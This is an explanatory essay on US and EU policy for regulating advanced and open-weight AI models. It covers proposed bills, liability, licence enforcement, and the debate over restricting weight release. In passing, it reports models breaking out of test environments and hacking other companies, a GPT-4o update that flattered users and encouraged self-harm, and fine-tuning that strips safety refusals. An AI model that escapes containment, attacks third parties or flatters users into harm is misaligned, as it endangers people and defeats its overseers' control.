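Members of the US Congress had made three main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI models by early December 2026. None is law, and one, the SAFE AI Act, is still a discussion draft. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

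| Proposal | Main sponsors | Condition for release | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards | Independent organisations |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Government approval | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government safety standards | Government evaluators inside the company |

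Hashim and colleagues describe no special treatment for open-weight models or models modified by others, but the general provisions would still affect them differently from hosted models. A check before release matters most for open weights because it is the last point at which the government can prevent copies from spreading. An emergency order could make a hosting company switch off a model, but it could not disable copies on private computers. If evaluators tested only the version that the developer planned to publish, they could approve a model that refuses every dangerous request but would answer them all after an hour of fine-tuning.

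The SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, one of the bill's sponsors, refers to recent incidents in which models broke out of test environments and hacked other companies. The liability rule fits cases in which a developer's model attacks a third party while carrying out some other task.

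Liability rules for unintended harm are less suited to an open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. If a criminal removes them and tells the model to attack a hospital, the harm is intended. If a start-up retrains a model and the new version causes damage that nobody intended, a court may have to decide whose model it was. Holding the original developer liable would discourage open release, since the developer would be paying for changes it never saw. Holding only the start-up liable might leave the victim with a claim against a company that cannot pay.

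Trahan has also proposed a liability bill, the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In Europe, Gomes points to the revised Product Liability Directive, which can make companies liable for modified models they deploy. He notes that liability gives commercial firms a reason to take care but does little about misuse by people outside business.

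Timing is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Raschka's comparison put the best open-weight model about three months behind closed models in December 2026. If that gap holds, companies could publish several generations of weights before the main rules applied. Chinese companies also develop the strongest open-weight models, and an American rule is harder to enforce against a company that can publish its weights from abroad.

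### What a licence can forbid

A developer can attach conditions to weights without a law requiring it. Meta's Llama models came with an acceptable use policy that prohibited military uses and espionage. In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had used an early Llama model with 13 billion weights to build ChatBIT, a military chatbot. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces. The researchers had described ChatBIT in a paper that June. They meant it to help gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions.

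Meta replied that any use of its models by the Chinese military was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". It also argued that one outdated version of an American model hardly mattered when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. Even if both were true, Meta had little means of stopping the use. It had no account to close, and a lawsuit against a foreign military institute would have been unlikely to succeed. Days after the report, Meta announced that it would make Llama available to American national security agencies and their contractors, an exception to its ban on military use.

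The case is better evidence about enforcement, and it is consistent with what Kamachee and colleagues say about the licence for the first Stable Diffusion. It does not show that Llama gave China an important military advantage. Reuters could not establish how capable ChatBIT was, and its builders trained it on only about 100,000 military dialogues. Even at a thousand tokens each, those dialogues would total 100 million tokens, about a ten-thousandth of the text Meta used to train the smallest early Llama models.

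Licences have more force against companies with assets and customers to lose. EU law gives developers a reason to keep their conditions few. The developer of a model without systemic risk is exempt from most documentation duties only if the licence lets people freely use, change and redistribute the model. The European Commission denies this exemption if the licence forbids commercial use or requires special permission above a certain number of users. It accepts proportionate, non-discriminatory restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. A developer can therefore forbid some dangerous uses and keep the exemption, but still has to rely on users to obey.

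### The arguments over restricting release

Bengio and colleagues emphasise in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that safeguards are easier to remove from open-weight models, that developers cannot recall the copies, and that people can use these models where nobody is monitoring them. Casper and colleagues illustrate the difference with two OpenAI releases. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025 and went back to the earlier version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month.

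A developer cannot recall a model once its weights are released, but a developer that waits can still publish them later, so a mistaken release is much worse than a mistaken delay. This argument is strongest for a model much more capable than those people can already download, and weaker for one whose release would add little to the existing risk.

Gomes replies that restricting the release of weights misses the real weakness, which is that a little fine-tuning can undo safety tuning. Qi and colleagues showed this for both a closed model and an open one. Gomes is right that keeping the weights private does not fix the weakness. But a company that fine-tunes its private model for customers can screen their examples, though imperfectly, test the resulting model, and close accounts, none of which the publisher of open weights can do.

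His second argument is that restriction would drive people to places with less oversight. He cites chip smuggling after the United States restricted exports, including a network that moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors, and a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders in which 69% suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using prohibited AI tools. These examples show that people evade restrictions on things they want, but not whether restricting the release of weights would increase harm, since a restriction that some people evade can still reduce the total number of users. The argument is more persuasive when an equally good model is available from another country. DeepSeek, a Chinese company working under American export controls, released such a model in January 2025, and a ban on American open weights would not have applied to it.

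Restricting model weights also harms people who don't intend to misuse them. According to research that Gomes cites, public cloud providers have data centres in only 39 countries and offer the processors that AI needs in only 30 of them. A government or company elsewhere can download a small model and run it on ordinary servers. Without that option, it has to send its data abroad and depend on a foreign supplier's prices and rules. Downloading a model also helps a hospital in a rich country that wants to analyse patient records on its own premises.

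Open weights are also useful for safety research. Casper and colleagues report that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model close to the most advanced ones. Arditi and colleagues needed more than an ordinary chat interface to find the refusal direction in 13 chat models, as did Hossain and colleagues to compare defences against retraining. Some of this same research also made safeguards easier to remove. Researchers could do part of the work with special access to closed models, but the developer would then decide who may examine them.

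Companies on both sides of the debate over open-weight models have commercial interests in the outcome. In July 2026, Nvidia organised an open letter opposing a ban or limits that the Trump administration was considering. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, recounts that OpenAI and Google signed only after people noticed their absence, and that Anthropic did not sign. He argues that limits would damage the wider AI industry, and he accuses Anthropic of opposing a ban while supporting rules that would remove what makes open models useful. Nvidia sells processors used to run open models, while Anthropic sells access to closed ones. These interests are a reason to look for evidence from people with less to gain, though they don't make either side wrong.

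### Options between open and closed

In a staged release, a developer first gives limited access to a model, for example through a hosted service, and publishes the weights later if no serious problem appears. Casper and colleagues list this among the main technical approaches to managing open-weight risk, because the developer can watch for unexpected uses and still change its safeguards or its plans. However, during the hosted stage the developer can see what people ask of the protected model, but not what the model could do after someone retrains it. To find that out, the developer would also need to fine-tune the model, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

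Gomes proposes moving control to the hardware, with chips that can prove what they are running, keep a record of training runs and limit large jobs on systems that cannot be verified. This could help against someone who trains a powerful model in secret. It has the same difficulty as the EU's one-third rule in preventing the removal of refusals, because the job can take only minutes. A limit low enough to prevent that would also stop most ordinary fine-tuning, and recording every small job would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers. Gomes acknowledges the civil liberties problems and the difficulty posed by the many older chips already in use.

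Lawmakers could also put duties on the sites that host models. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider of a model is the developer who uploads it, not the repository. A separate law could require hosts to remove models advertised for crime, respond to complaints within a fixed time or keep records of who uploaded what. Such duties are practical because hosts are few and easy to find. But hosts would have to check more than a model's name, because uploaders can disguise models, as they did with models of real people after Civitai's ban. Laws on non-consensual imagery already target some of the tools and services involved. General chat models without refusals have many lawful uses, so hosts would find it harder to decide which of them to remove.

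A milder rule would require identity checks for people who download the most capable models. The European Commission allows such checks for models released as open source, as long as they do not discriminate unfairly, for example by country of origin. The checks might deter casual misuse and would give investigators an initial list of people who downloaded the model. They would not stop a determined group for long, because one verified user can share the file with everyone else.
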